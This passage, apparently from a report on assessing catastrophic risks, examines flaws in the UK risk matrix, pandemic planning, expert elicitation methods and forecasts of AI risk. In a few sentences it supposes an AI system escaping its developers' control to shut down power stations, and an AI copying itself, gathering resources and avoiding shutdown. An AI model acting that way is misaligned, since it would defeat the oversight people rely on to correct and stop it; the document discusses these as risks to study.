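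The likelihood scores for attacks and floods are still not quite comparable. A 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, while a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year. An attack and a flood with the same score can therefore differ in annual probability by a factor of two and a half.

A scenario's impact score also depends on how officials combine the dimensions of harm. Suppose a scenario scores 5 for human welfare and 1 for each of the other six dimensions. Its average is about 1.6, which would make it a limited risk at most. The 2026 guide describes the impact score as driven by the most severe consequences, which would make the same scenario catastrophic. UKHSA averages a different set of measures. For triaging catastrophes, scoring by the most severe consequences is safer, since averaging can give a low rank to a disease that kills a great many people but does little other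 damage.

### A pandemic from an unknown pathogen

The register gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact. Of the significant risks listed in the guide, this is the best example of a catastrophe without a credible probability, yet it has one of the highest likelihood scores on the grid.

The guide does not show how officials arrived at the band, but an older calculation probably indicates the reasoning. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, a briefing for a new health secretary in 2018 put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century. Over five years that gives

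1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

which is comfortably inside the band. The band can also absorb a good deal of error. Any rate between one pandemic in 98 years and one in 18 years leads to the same score. UKHSA counts four influenza pandemics in the past 100 years, and with COVID-19 that makes five, or about 23% over five years.

This is decent evidence about pandemics in general, but the register is supposed to give the likelihood of the reasonable worst case, in which up to half the population falls ill. In the 2023 edition, described in the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, that scenario could kill 840,000 people in the UK. Most of the pandemics in the count were much milder. If one pandemic in a century is that severe, the five-year probability is 4.9%, just below the band, and if two are, it is 9.6%. Whether COVID-19 counts is debatable, because lockdowns and vaccines reduced deaths, while the scenario assumes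 no countermeasure works.

The 2018 briefing made the same mistake when it paired a 3% chance of any pandemic with the 750,000 deaths of the worst one. Multiplying them gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, which is right only if every pandemic is as deadly as the worst one.

An unknown pathogen may also differ from those in the record, for instance if somebody engineered it. In June 2026, a month before the register came out, UKHSA declined to score disease X because it did not consider the method appropriate for "an entirely hypothetical threat". It scored an influenza pandemic and a coronavirus pandemic instead, and expected a real disease X to resemble one of its scenarios. The register's figure of 5–25% is probably also an estimate for familiar kinds of pandemic, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. The figure is credible as an estimate of how often pandemics happen, but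 it has much weaker support as an estimate for a pathogen unlike any so far.

### Risks that resist a score

The method has, or once had, a minimum likelihood. A document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, apparently written for the 2019 assessment, generally requires evidence that a risk has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. The version from about 2016 sets an equivalent minimum for natural hazards and accidents of 1 in 20,000 over five years. An attack can qualify without a numerical estimate if there is credible evidence that somebody has the intent and the capability, and the later document also requires evidence that the country is vulnerable. The method descriptions published with the 2023 and 2026 registers do not mention the minimum, so it may no longer apply.

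The later document also misstates the floor as a percentage, giving 0.00001% instead of 0.001%. A department that relied on the percentage would have used a floor of 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000. For most risks, nobody could tell from the evidence which of those two probabilities was closer to the truth.

A floor on likelihood can exclude a risk with a large expected loss. A catastrophe with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone in the UK, about 67 million people, would have an expected toll of about 670 deaths a year. A disaster with a 5% chance of killing 1,000 people within five years would have an expected toll of about 10 deaths a year. If the probability of the first were slightly below the floor, the method would exclude it and keep the second.

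The government monitors excluded risks on a list of "risks under review". Some are excluded because they are too unlikely, some because the harm would be too small or would resemble that of a more likely risk, and some because there is not enough evidence to assess them. The last group needs investigation as well as monitoring, because the lack of an estimate is not evidence that the danger is small.

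The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that wear down the economy, security or way of life. The 2020 register included some of these, but the UK government dropped them from its classified assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023. In July 2025 it published a separate study of 26 chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which includes AI, climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the spread of engineering biology.

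According to the analysis, traditional probabilistic assessment works less well for systemic, long-lasting risks. For each risk, the analysis gathers evidence on the present situation, uses scenarios and workshops to explore how it might develop, and maps how it could interact with other risks. Users can then combine several chronic risks into a story and test their plans against it. This is more honest than inventing a percentage for climate change, which is already happening and won't occur on a single date.

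AI fits less easily among the chronic risks, because some of the harms people fear would be sudden. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and shut down power stations, that would be an acute event by the register's definition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, complained in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) that AI was missing from the acute risks. The 2026 guide partly addresses this by requiring departments to show how chronic risks, including AI, could cause or worsen acute events. It also notes that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. But this treats AI as something that worsens other listed risks, so neither document might cover a catastrophe that began with an AI system's own behaviour.

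### Planning for influenza

From 2005 until COVID-19 arrived, UK assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. They listed new infectious diseases separately, with a far smaller worst case.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from an emerging infectious disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
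| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The public saw much the same contrast in an edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (chapter 2), which gave up to 750,000 deaths for influenza and about 100 for a new disease. COVID-19, a new disease, caused about 51,000 deaths in the UK in the first six months.

The smaller figure, a worst case of 200 deaths, came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that spread much less easily than COVID-19. In 2013, the health department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised that a new infectious disease was likely to emerge, but that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact could at this stage be suggested". The assessment still needed an entry, so the department based one on SARS.

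The two scenarios also rested on different assumptions about the response. For influenza, the department left out the effect of countermeasures, on the grounds that nobody could predict it. In the 2019 version of the new-disease scenario, it assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. This difference accounts for some of the gap between 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from the new disease. Nobody had a scenario in which a new disease spread too fast for the available contact tracers.

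The method made it hard to add a new scenario. Officials asked whether it had consequences that no other risk captured, and whether it was much more likely than risks with similar consequences. A coronavirus pandemic would probably have failed both tests, because its effects seemed similar to those of influenza and it seemed less likely. But influenza was a poor guide to what the UK would need, including mass testing, tracing and isolation. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

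Her report found that planners had concentrated on coping with deaths instead of preventing them, and had paid too little attention to people already in poor health. They had also largely ignored how one emergency, or the response to it, could cause another. The lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020, but the risk assessment had not considered the effects of a lockdown.

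Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that no government could plan for everything and that her unit did not have the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. She said the UK relied on building general capabilities and adapting them quickly. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of failing to predict COVID-19, since no list of scenarios can be complete, but it is less convincing as a defence of having one scenario for all large pandemics. Two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared since 2000, and it would have taken little work to write a second scenario about a coronavirus that spread like influenza.

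In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method. The academy's *NSRA Methodology Review* listed, among other questions, whether to replace the single influenza scenario with several pandemic ones. The academy recommended a range of scenarios for every risk. *Building resilience*, the academy's public account of the lessons, also recommends basing decisions on impact and preparedness, with less focus on likelihood. The inquiry agreed with both recommendations.

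The first recommendation addresses the failure directly, but COVID-19 provides weaker support for the second. The matrix did not include a coronavirus pandemic, so likelihood scores could not have placed one near the bottom. Ranking by impact alone would also reward people for imagining scenarios with more deaths. The academy's emphasis on preparedness is more useful, because a department can find out how many tests it could process in a week much more easily than it can estimate the chance of needing them.

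The government has since adopted some of these ideas. The 2023 register had a more general pandemic scenario, with variations for a coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection, but its main numbers still came from influenza. CLTR found that the assumption that 2.5% of patients would die came from a 2011 influenza strategy, and pointed out that a government modelling group had said in 2018 that a higher rate could not be ruled out. By July 2025, the UK government (2025) had created new expert panels, planned a review of the method and begun work with the academy on a pilot to compare the country's capabilities with a broader range of scenarios. In 2026 the Cabinet Office said its approach now included all five routes by which diseases spread.

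The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* sets out the inquiry's recommendation that the government go further and stop relying on single worst cases. The 2026 register still gives each risk a reasonable worst-case scenario. UKHSA's assessment also repeats part of the old problem. It rates outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola and Nipah as minor or limited, partly because UKHSA expects early detection to contain them, and it has pandemic scenarios only for respiratory infections. UKHSA acknowledges that this may skew the results and may add other scenarios in later editions.

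### Attackers who change their plans

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which used probabilities to estimate the danger from a range of biological agents. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review it. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. More fundamentally, it criticised the assessment for giving terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, as if they were natural events, when terrorists can observe a country's defences and change their plans.

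Fixed probabilities can overstate the benefit of a defense when attackers adapt to it. Suppose that terrorists planning an attack have a 60% chance of using anthrax, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 40% chance of using plague, which would kill 800. The expected toll is 600 + 320 = 920 deaths. The government then buys treatments that would reduce the deaths from an anthrax attack to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 60 + 320 = 380, so the treatments appear to save 540 lives. But if the terrorists hear about the treatments and switch to plague, the toll is 800, and the treatments save only 120.

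The opposite assumption, that attackers always find the most damaging option, can be just as misleading. Terrorists may know how to make only one agent, or may never learn what is in the government's warehouses. An analyst can calculate the result under both assumptions. If a measure is worthwhile only when attackers fail to react, its value depends on a guess about their behaviour. The value of general protection, such as better disease surveillance, depends less on that guess because it helps against many agents.

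The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments, which left it free to decide which ones qualified. It also prepared a technical response to the draft review (Department of Homeland Security, 2008).

The UK's method shares part of the problem. It treats vulnerability as one factor in an attack's likelihood, so better protection for airports should lower the score for an attack on one. Some of the danger may then move to railway stations, whose score should rise. Reassessing attacks over a short period helps officials notice such changes after they happen, but a grid that scores each attack separately cannot show them in advance.

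### Errors built into the grid

Even with perfect estimates of likelihood and impact, a matrix can put risks in the wrong order. The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined this problem in a well-known paper of 2008. Take two risks with these values:

| Risk | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9% | 900 | 8.1 |
| B | 1.1% | 500 | 5.5 |

Both death tolls are between 201 and 1,000, so both rate as moderate on the scales given earlier. But the likelihood bands divide at 1%, so A scores 2 for likelihood and B scores 3. B therefore ranks higher, even though A's expected loss is almost 50% larger, because the scores reflect the small difference in probability but not the larger difference in deaths.

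Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when the more severe risks tend to be less likely, as is often true of disasters. In one of his examples, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1. A risk is high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below it, and medium otherwise. Suppose the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is medium, with an expected loss of 0.09. One with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low, with an expected loss of 0.14. Every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so the matrix gets all these comparisons wrong, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

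This example depends on an unusually crude grid. The UK's is better because its likelihood bands grow fivefold at each step, as do UKHSA's death bands after the first. Moving up one band on either axis therefore multiplies expected deaths by roughly five, and the middle of the grid gives a fair idea of expected deaths. Two risks in the same middle cell can still differ in expected deaths by a factor of 25.

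The larger errors are at the edges of the matrix, where catastrophe hypotheses usually fall. The top impact band has no upper limit. On UKHSA's scale, a disaster that kills 6,000 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills all 67 million people in the country. If the smaller disaster has a probability of 1.1% and the larger one 0.9%, the smaller one ranks higher, even though it has 66 expected deaths and the larger one has about 600,000. In the 2026 register, a major failure of the drinking water supply shares a cell with the disease X pandemic, although the water failure would presumably kill far fewer people.

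The lowest likelihood band has a similar fault, because it covers everything below 0.2%. If the estimates for hypothesis A in the first section, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, were probabilities over five years, they would all fit into the two lowest bands. The register shows uncertainty as lines on its grid, so this ten-thousandfold disagreement would appear as a short line and look like moderate confidence that the risk was unlikely.

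Using more bands or printing the original estimates beside the scores could fix these errors. A government still could not decide how to divide its budget from the matrix alone, because, as Cox also argued, a matrix does not show what each measure would cost or how much harm it would prevent. A severe risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less money than a moderate one with a cheap remedy.

### Why governments keep the matrix

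The best argument for a matrix is that it requires the departments filling it in to define a scenario, use the same scales and answer questions from outside experts. Without one, the health department would describe a pandemic in deaths, the energy department would describe a power failure in lost megawatts, and ministers would have to compare the two by instinct. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) was the first to put malicious and accidental, domestic and international risks in a single framework, so that officials could compare them directly.

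Its foreword also told readers to concentrate on the planning that follows from the risks "rather than where specific risks fall on the matrix". On this view, Cox's criticism misses the point, because nobody should use the grid as an exact ranking. An official who sees that a national power failure would be catastrophic has a reason to ask about generators, regardless of whether the likelihood score is 1 or 2. Many emergencies share consequences that a government can plan for without ranking the emergencies.

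A risk's position on the matrix has mattered more than the foreword suggests. The method document that appears to belong to the same assessment used the matrix's colours to help decide which risks were likely to need a specific plan and which could share a general one, so a small change in an uncertain estimate could change how the country prepared for a risk near a boundary. The shared scales are still useful, particularly for floods and power failures, for which departments have records. For a danger that has never occurred, the likelihood score is mostly the judgement of the experts the department consulted, and its quality depends on how the department chose them and combined their answers.

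## Eliciting and combining expert judgement

When records and models cannot provide a probability, a department usually asks experts. A single expert gives only one opinion, and in a meeting the most senior person may settle the answer. Structured expert elicitation is meant to prevent both problems by using a fixed procedure to collect, check and combine judgements. The main procedures differ in how much the experts talk to one another and whether they are tested.

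### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method began at RAND in the early 1950s. Organisers send experts a questionnaire, and each expert answers it separately, with reasons. The organisers then circulate a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity helps experts change their minds and makes it harder for them to defer to a famous colleague. Horizon scans use a version of this method.

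In one early study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth questionnaire, the highest answer was only about twice the lowest. Nobody knew the right answer, so nobody could tell whether the experts had learned from one another or drifted towards the middle.

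The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has experts discuss a question without requiring them to agree. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and a percentage confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who checks whether they interpreted the question differently and whether some of them missed evidence. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates.

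Experts choose different confidence levels for their ranges, so the analyst first converts the ranges to the same level. Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 20 and is 60% confident in a range of 10 to 30. To turn this into an 80% range, the analyst stretches each side by 80/60, which gives about 7 to 33. This assumes the expert's 60% can be trusted, but most experts are too confident.

### Cooke's classical model

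In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed what he called the classical model, which measures this overconfidence and weights the experts accordingly. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes how to run it.

The analyst writes two sets of questions in the same format. The questions of interest are the ones the department needs answered. The test questions come from the same field and have answers that the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions for a workshop of a day or more. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

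The calibration score compares these expected shares, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), with the shares s that the expert actually achieved on M test questions. The analyst calculates

D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

D is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The score is the probability, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

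An expert could achieve good calibration with ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also uses an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the score is the sum of f × ln(f/r) over the same four intervals, where f is the probability the expert assigns to an interval and r is the interval's share of the whole range being considered. On a scale of 0 to 100, 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. The analyst averages these scores across all questions.

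An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration falls below a chosen cutoff. TU Delft's *The calibration score of the DM (2)*, part of an online course, gives a fictional example with five test questions, which two of the experts answered as follows.

| Truth | Expert B (5%, 50%, 95%) | Expert C (5%, 50%, 95%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 20, 23, 34 | 20, 25, 28 |
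| 11 | 8, 10, 11 | 10, 13, 15 |
| 68 | 60, 70, 90 | 65, 67, 70 |
| 47 | 20, 35, 45 | 42, 44, 46 |
| 31 | 30, 35, 40 | 32, 33, 35 |

B's ranges miss one answer and C's miss two, but C's ranges are much narrower.

| | Expert B | Expert C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in the four intervals | 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
| D | 1.83 | 3.45 |
| Calibration | 0.608 | 0.327 |
| Information | 0.558 | 1.354 |
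| Product | 0.339 | 0.443 |
| Weight | 43% | 57% |

C gets more weight despite worse calibration. A third expert in the example gives narrow ranges that miss all five answers, and gets less than 0.01% of the weight.

With so few questions, a single answer can change the weights a lot. The answer to the second question, 11, is at the top of B's range. If it had been 12, B's calibration would have fallen to about 0.10 and B's weight to 11%. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into small differences in calibration, and they consider even the difference between 0.83 and 0.39 on ten questions small. The score is better at identifying experts who are badly wrong, like the third expert.

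The last step is to combine the experts' distributions, not their percentiles. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions keeps both original ranges plausible. The analyst then scores the combined distribution on the test questions as if it were another expert, and compares its score with that of an equally weighted combination.

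### Performance weights against equal weights

Testing is valuable even if the department never uses the weights, because most experts score badly. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reviewed 49 studies that used the classical model, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of 516 experts, about a quarter, had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold in a statistical test. Most studies had at least one expert who passed, but reputation is a poor guide to who will pass. Cooke wrote in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

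Luck alone does not explain the differences in experts' performance. Cooke and his co-authors randomly shuffled each study's answers among its experts 1,000 times. If the differences were due only to chance, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20.

Performance weights will look good on the questions used to calculate them, so whether they improve the combined answer has to be tested on other questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) did this by cross-validation, calculating the weights from 80% of a study's test questions, scoring the combined answer on the other 20%, and repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies on the product of calibration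 and information.

Nearly all of that advantage came from information. On calibration alone, equal weights did better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke and his co-authors think much narrower ranges are worth this small loss of calibration, and for setting an insurance premium or choosing the height of a flood wall they may well be. The loss is harder to accept when triaging catastrophes, because the main danger is an extreme outcome that the range leaves out. With ten test questions, the comparison also uses only two at a time, which is too few to measure calibration well.

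Performance weights also take time, because somebody has to find good test questions. After a case study in ecology, Victoria Hemming and colleagues concluded that decision-makers must judge whether the effort is worthwhile. Asking experts for full ranges seems worthwhile whether or not their answers are weighted. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their best estimates was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

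### Skill on questions that nobody can check

The classical model assumes that an expert who does well on the test questions will also do well on the questions of interest. This assumption is reasonable for beef samples, but nobody can check it for an event that has never happened.

Hanea and Nane describe a mild version of the problem. A parasite had infected a species of oyster for the first time, so the analysts had no data on that combination from which to write test questions. They asked instead about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. These are close substitutes, but Hanea and Nane say researchers still do not know how well experts extend their knowledge to related subjects. They also cite studies in which people who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. This matters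 for catastrophes because they often require several safeguards to fail together.

Some hypotheses lack even closely related test questions. A virologist asked about an engineered pandemic can answer test questions about past outbreaks, but none of those was engineered. An AI researcher asked about loss of control can predict next year's AI test scores, but nobody knows whether people who predict scores well also predict how a system will behave once it can evade its developers. These hypotheses also concern yes-or-no events, while the classical model is built for quantities such as lengths or numbers of deaths. Analysts have rarely used its version for yes-or-no events, which needs many more test questions.

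Evidence from forecasting suggests that skill on one kind of question often fails to carry over to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions about AI, whose technical predictions mostly held up but whose predictions about politics and culture mostly did not. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers do not yet know how quickly that success declines on unusual ones.

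### Ice sheets

Climate science is a favourable case for elicitation because glaciologists know the relevant physics and can answer test questions about real ice. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Cooke, published an elicitation on how much Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level.

| Warming by 2100 | Median contribution by 2100 | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
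| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

When expanding seawater and melting glaciers were included, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise under 5°C of warming was above 2 metres. The spread was wider than in an earlier elicitation because the experts had become less certain about how fast ice might flow. For 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres.

The panel's test results give reasons for caution about the exact figures. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) looked at where the true answers to 16 test questions fell in the distributions of 20 experts. The choice of question explained 55% of the variation and the choice of expert less than 2%, so the experts tended to be wrong in the same way. On two of the questions, all 20 gave a middle estimate that was too low, and weighting the experts differently cannot correct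 an error they all share.

The weights were also unstable. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated them using different sets of 13 test questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those experts had weights that ranged from 0 to 100%. In the earlier elicitation, the best-scoring combination used the distributions of only two experts. Hanea and Nane reply that the other experts still contribute, because their answers help set the range of values considered and show whether the result would hold if an expert were removed.

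The IPCC used the 2019 results in its 2021 report but assigned them low confidence and kept them out of its main projections. That was probably right. The elicitation recorded what specialists believed in 2018, before later modelling made a runaway collapse of ice cliffs this century look much less likely. Experts who based their extreme values on that mechanism might now lower them, while those impressed by the collapse of Hektoria might raise them. An elicitation cannot be rerun with one assumption changed, as a physical model can, so the organisers would have to ask everyone again.

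### Pathogens

The World Health Organization (WHO) ranks pathogens to guide research into vaccines, tests and treatments, and it asks experts to score traits instead of probabilities. For its 2018 list, experts weighted criteria and scored diseases against them. The criteria included how easily a disease spreads between people, how often it kills, how likely it is to jump from animals, how it might evolve, whether countermeasures exist, and how much it could disrupt society. The final list included Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, SARS, MERS and "Disease X".

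Scores of this kind are easier to defend than a probability, since virologists can point to evidence on each trait. The ranking still depends on the weights. Suppose one disease scores 9 out of 10 for spread and 2 for severity, and another scores 3 and 9. If spread counts for 60% of the total, the first leads by 6.2 to 5.4. If it counts for 40%, the second leads by 6.6 to 4.8. Adding scores can also give a high total to a disease that will not cause a pandemic because it cannot spread between people. The 2018 list included Rift Valley fever, which people catch mainly from livestock and mosquitoes. It can cause dangerous outbreaks but would be out of place on a list of possible pandemics.

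In 2024 the WHO shifted its attention from single diseases to families of pathogens. More than 200 scientists reviewed 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria, covering 1,652 pathogens. They rated each family's risk of causing an international emergency as high, medium or low. They also picked "prototype" pathogens, which researchers can study to learn things that would apply to unknown relatives.

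Experience since 2018 mostly supports the change from species to families. COVID-19 was not on the 2018 list, but two of its relatives were, and work on the MERS virus helped scientists design COVID-19 vaccines quickly. Mpox, which caused an international emergency in 2022, was also missing, although its relative smallpox was one of the best-studied viruses. A family is a better unit for triage than a species when the same research would help against all its members. Triage by family offers less protection against a pathogen from a neglected family, or one that somebody has engineered to differ from its relatives.

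### 272 experts on 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study on AI in three rounds, from September to November 2025, and published it in June 2026. They recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. For each of the 24 risk subdomains in the AI Risk Repository, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

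Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were still above 5%. These were the five with the highest average severity when nobody added safeguards:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
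| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The five have nearly the same mean severity. Their probabilities appear to differ more, but the study doesn't show whether the experts consider dangerous capabilities or competitive dynamics more likely to end in catastrophe. The gap between those two averages is 4.9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 12 points if the averages are treated as independent.

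Two risks can differ even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap slightly, yet the same calculation puts the gap between the two risks at 2 to 15 points, which is moderate evidence of a real difference in opinion. But 24 risks make 276 pairs, and a few gaps of that size would turn up by chance even if the experts rated all the risks alike. Each expert also rated only the subjects they claimed to know, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk, so part of any gap may come from comparing different people.

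The top level of the scale, "catastrophic", also covers harms of very different severity. It begins at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, with similar entries for harms such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Several hurricanes have each caused losses of that size. If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert thinking of very expensive fraud caused by AI and one thinking of a pandemic caused by AI could both answer 20%. Saeri and colleagues admit that the entries may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different harms in mind.

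Saeri and colleagues also warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Nobody checked their accuracy with test questions. An average can also hide disagreement. If four experts say 5% and a fifth says 90%, the average is 22%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that the participants disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

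The 95% intervals cover none of these problems, because they show only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far those experts might be from the truth. The study gives a fair picture of which risks such specialists worry about most, with weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities near the top. It does not justify ranking the risks from 1 to 24, and its percentages should not be used in an expected-loss calculation.

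### The persuasion tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters failed to agree about the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's reasoning. The final median forecasts were still 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

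In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute assessed the tournament's short-term questions that had been resolved. It found that the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and that a person's accuracy on these questions was only weakly related to their views on long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 an AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

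In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

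Other reviews are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that most median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Only the forecast for a test of hacking skill was far off, at 62% against a result of 82%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that their own scenario was too fast, with AI advancing at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. Most of the misses that Todd lists also reflect a single error, expecting the faster trend that began in 2024 to slow down, so they are not independent tests. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

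These results should lower trust in superforecasters' predictions of how fast AI will progress, but they do less to settle the dispute about extinction. The probability of extinction from AI is the chance that very powerful AI arrives this century times the chance that it then causes extinction. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by putting the first chance at 50% and the second at 0.76%. If recent progress made the arrival certain, the estimate would only double to 0.76%, still about a quarter of the experts' figure. The rest of the gap depends on the chance that such AI would cause extinction, which mathematics tests don't measure.

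### Using an elicitation without its numbers

Experts' reasons often stay useful for longer than their percentages. In 2022 Bamber's team re-examined the ice-sheet elicitation to find out why the ranges were so wide. For this century, the main sources of uncertainty were the ice shelves of West Antarctica and surface melting in Greenland. For the next century, under 5°C of warming, the main source was the flow of ice in East Antarctica. A research agency can use these findings to decide where to send its instruments, whether or not 178 centimetres was a good estimate. Other scientists can also check an expert's reasons without knowing how well calibrated that expert was.

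Elicitation can also help identify what experts disagree about. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group worried about AI, whose median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and a group of sceptics, whose median was 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most useful was a finding by independent testers that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected even this to close only a small part of the gap, partly because many of their disagreements were about how quickly the world would change over much longer periods. An agency that funds tests for self-copying would still get evidence that both sides had agreed in advance to take seriously.

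Experts sometimes disagree about values rather than evidence. In the AI Delphi study, they differed over who was vulnerable to each risk, which better data could resolve. They also differed over who was responsible for dealing with it, which Saeri and colleagues consider largely a question of values. That question is for ministers and legislators to decide.

Groups can agree on a rough ordering even when their numerical estimates differ. The tournament's two groups gave very different median estimates for the year 2100, but they agreed on some comparisons. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the experts are specialists in the hazard concerned.

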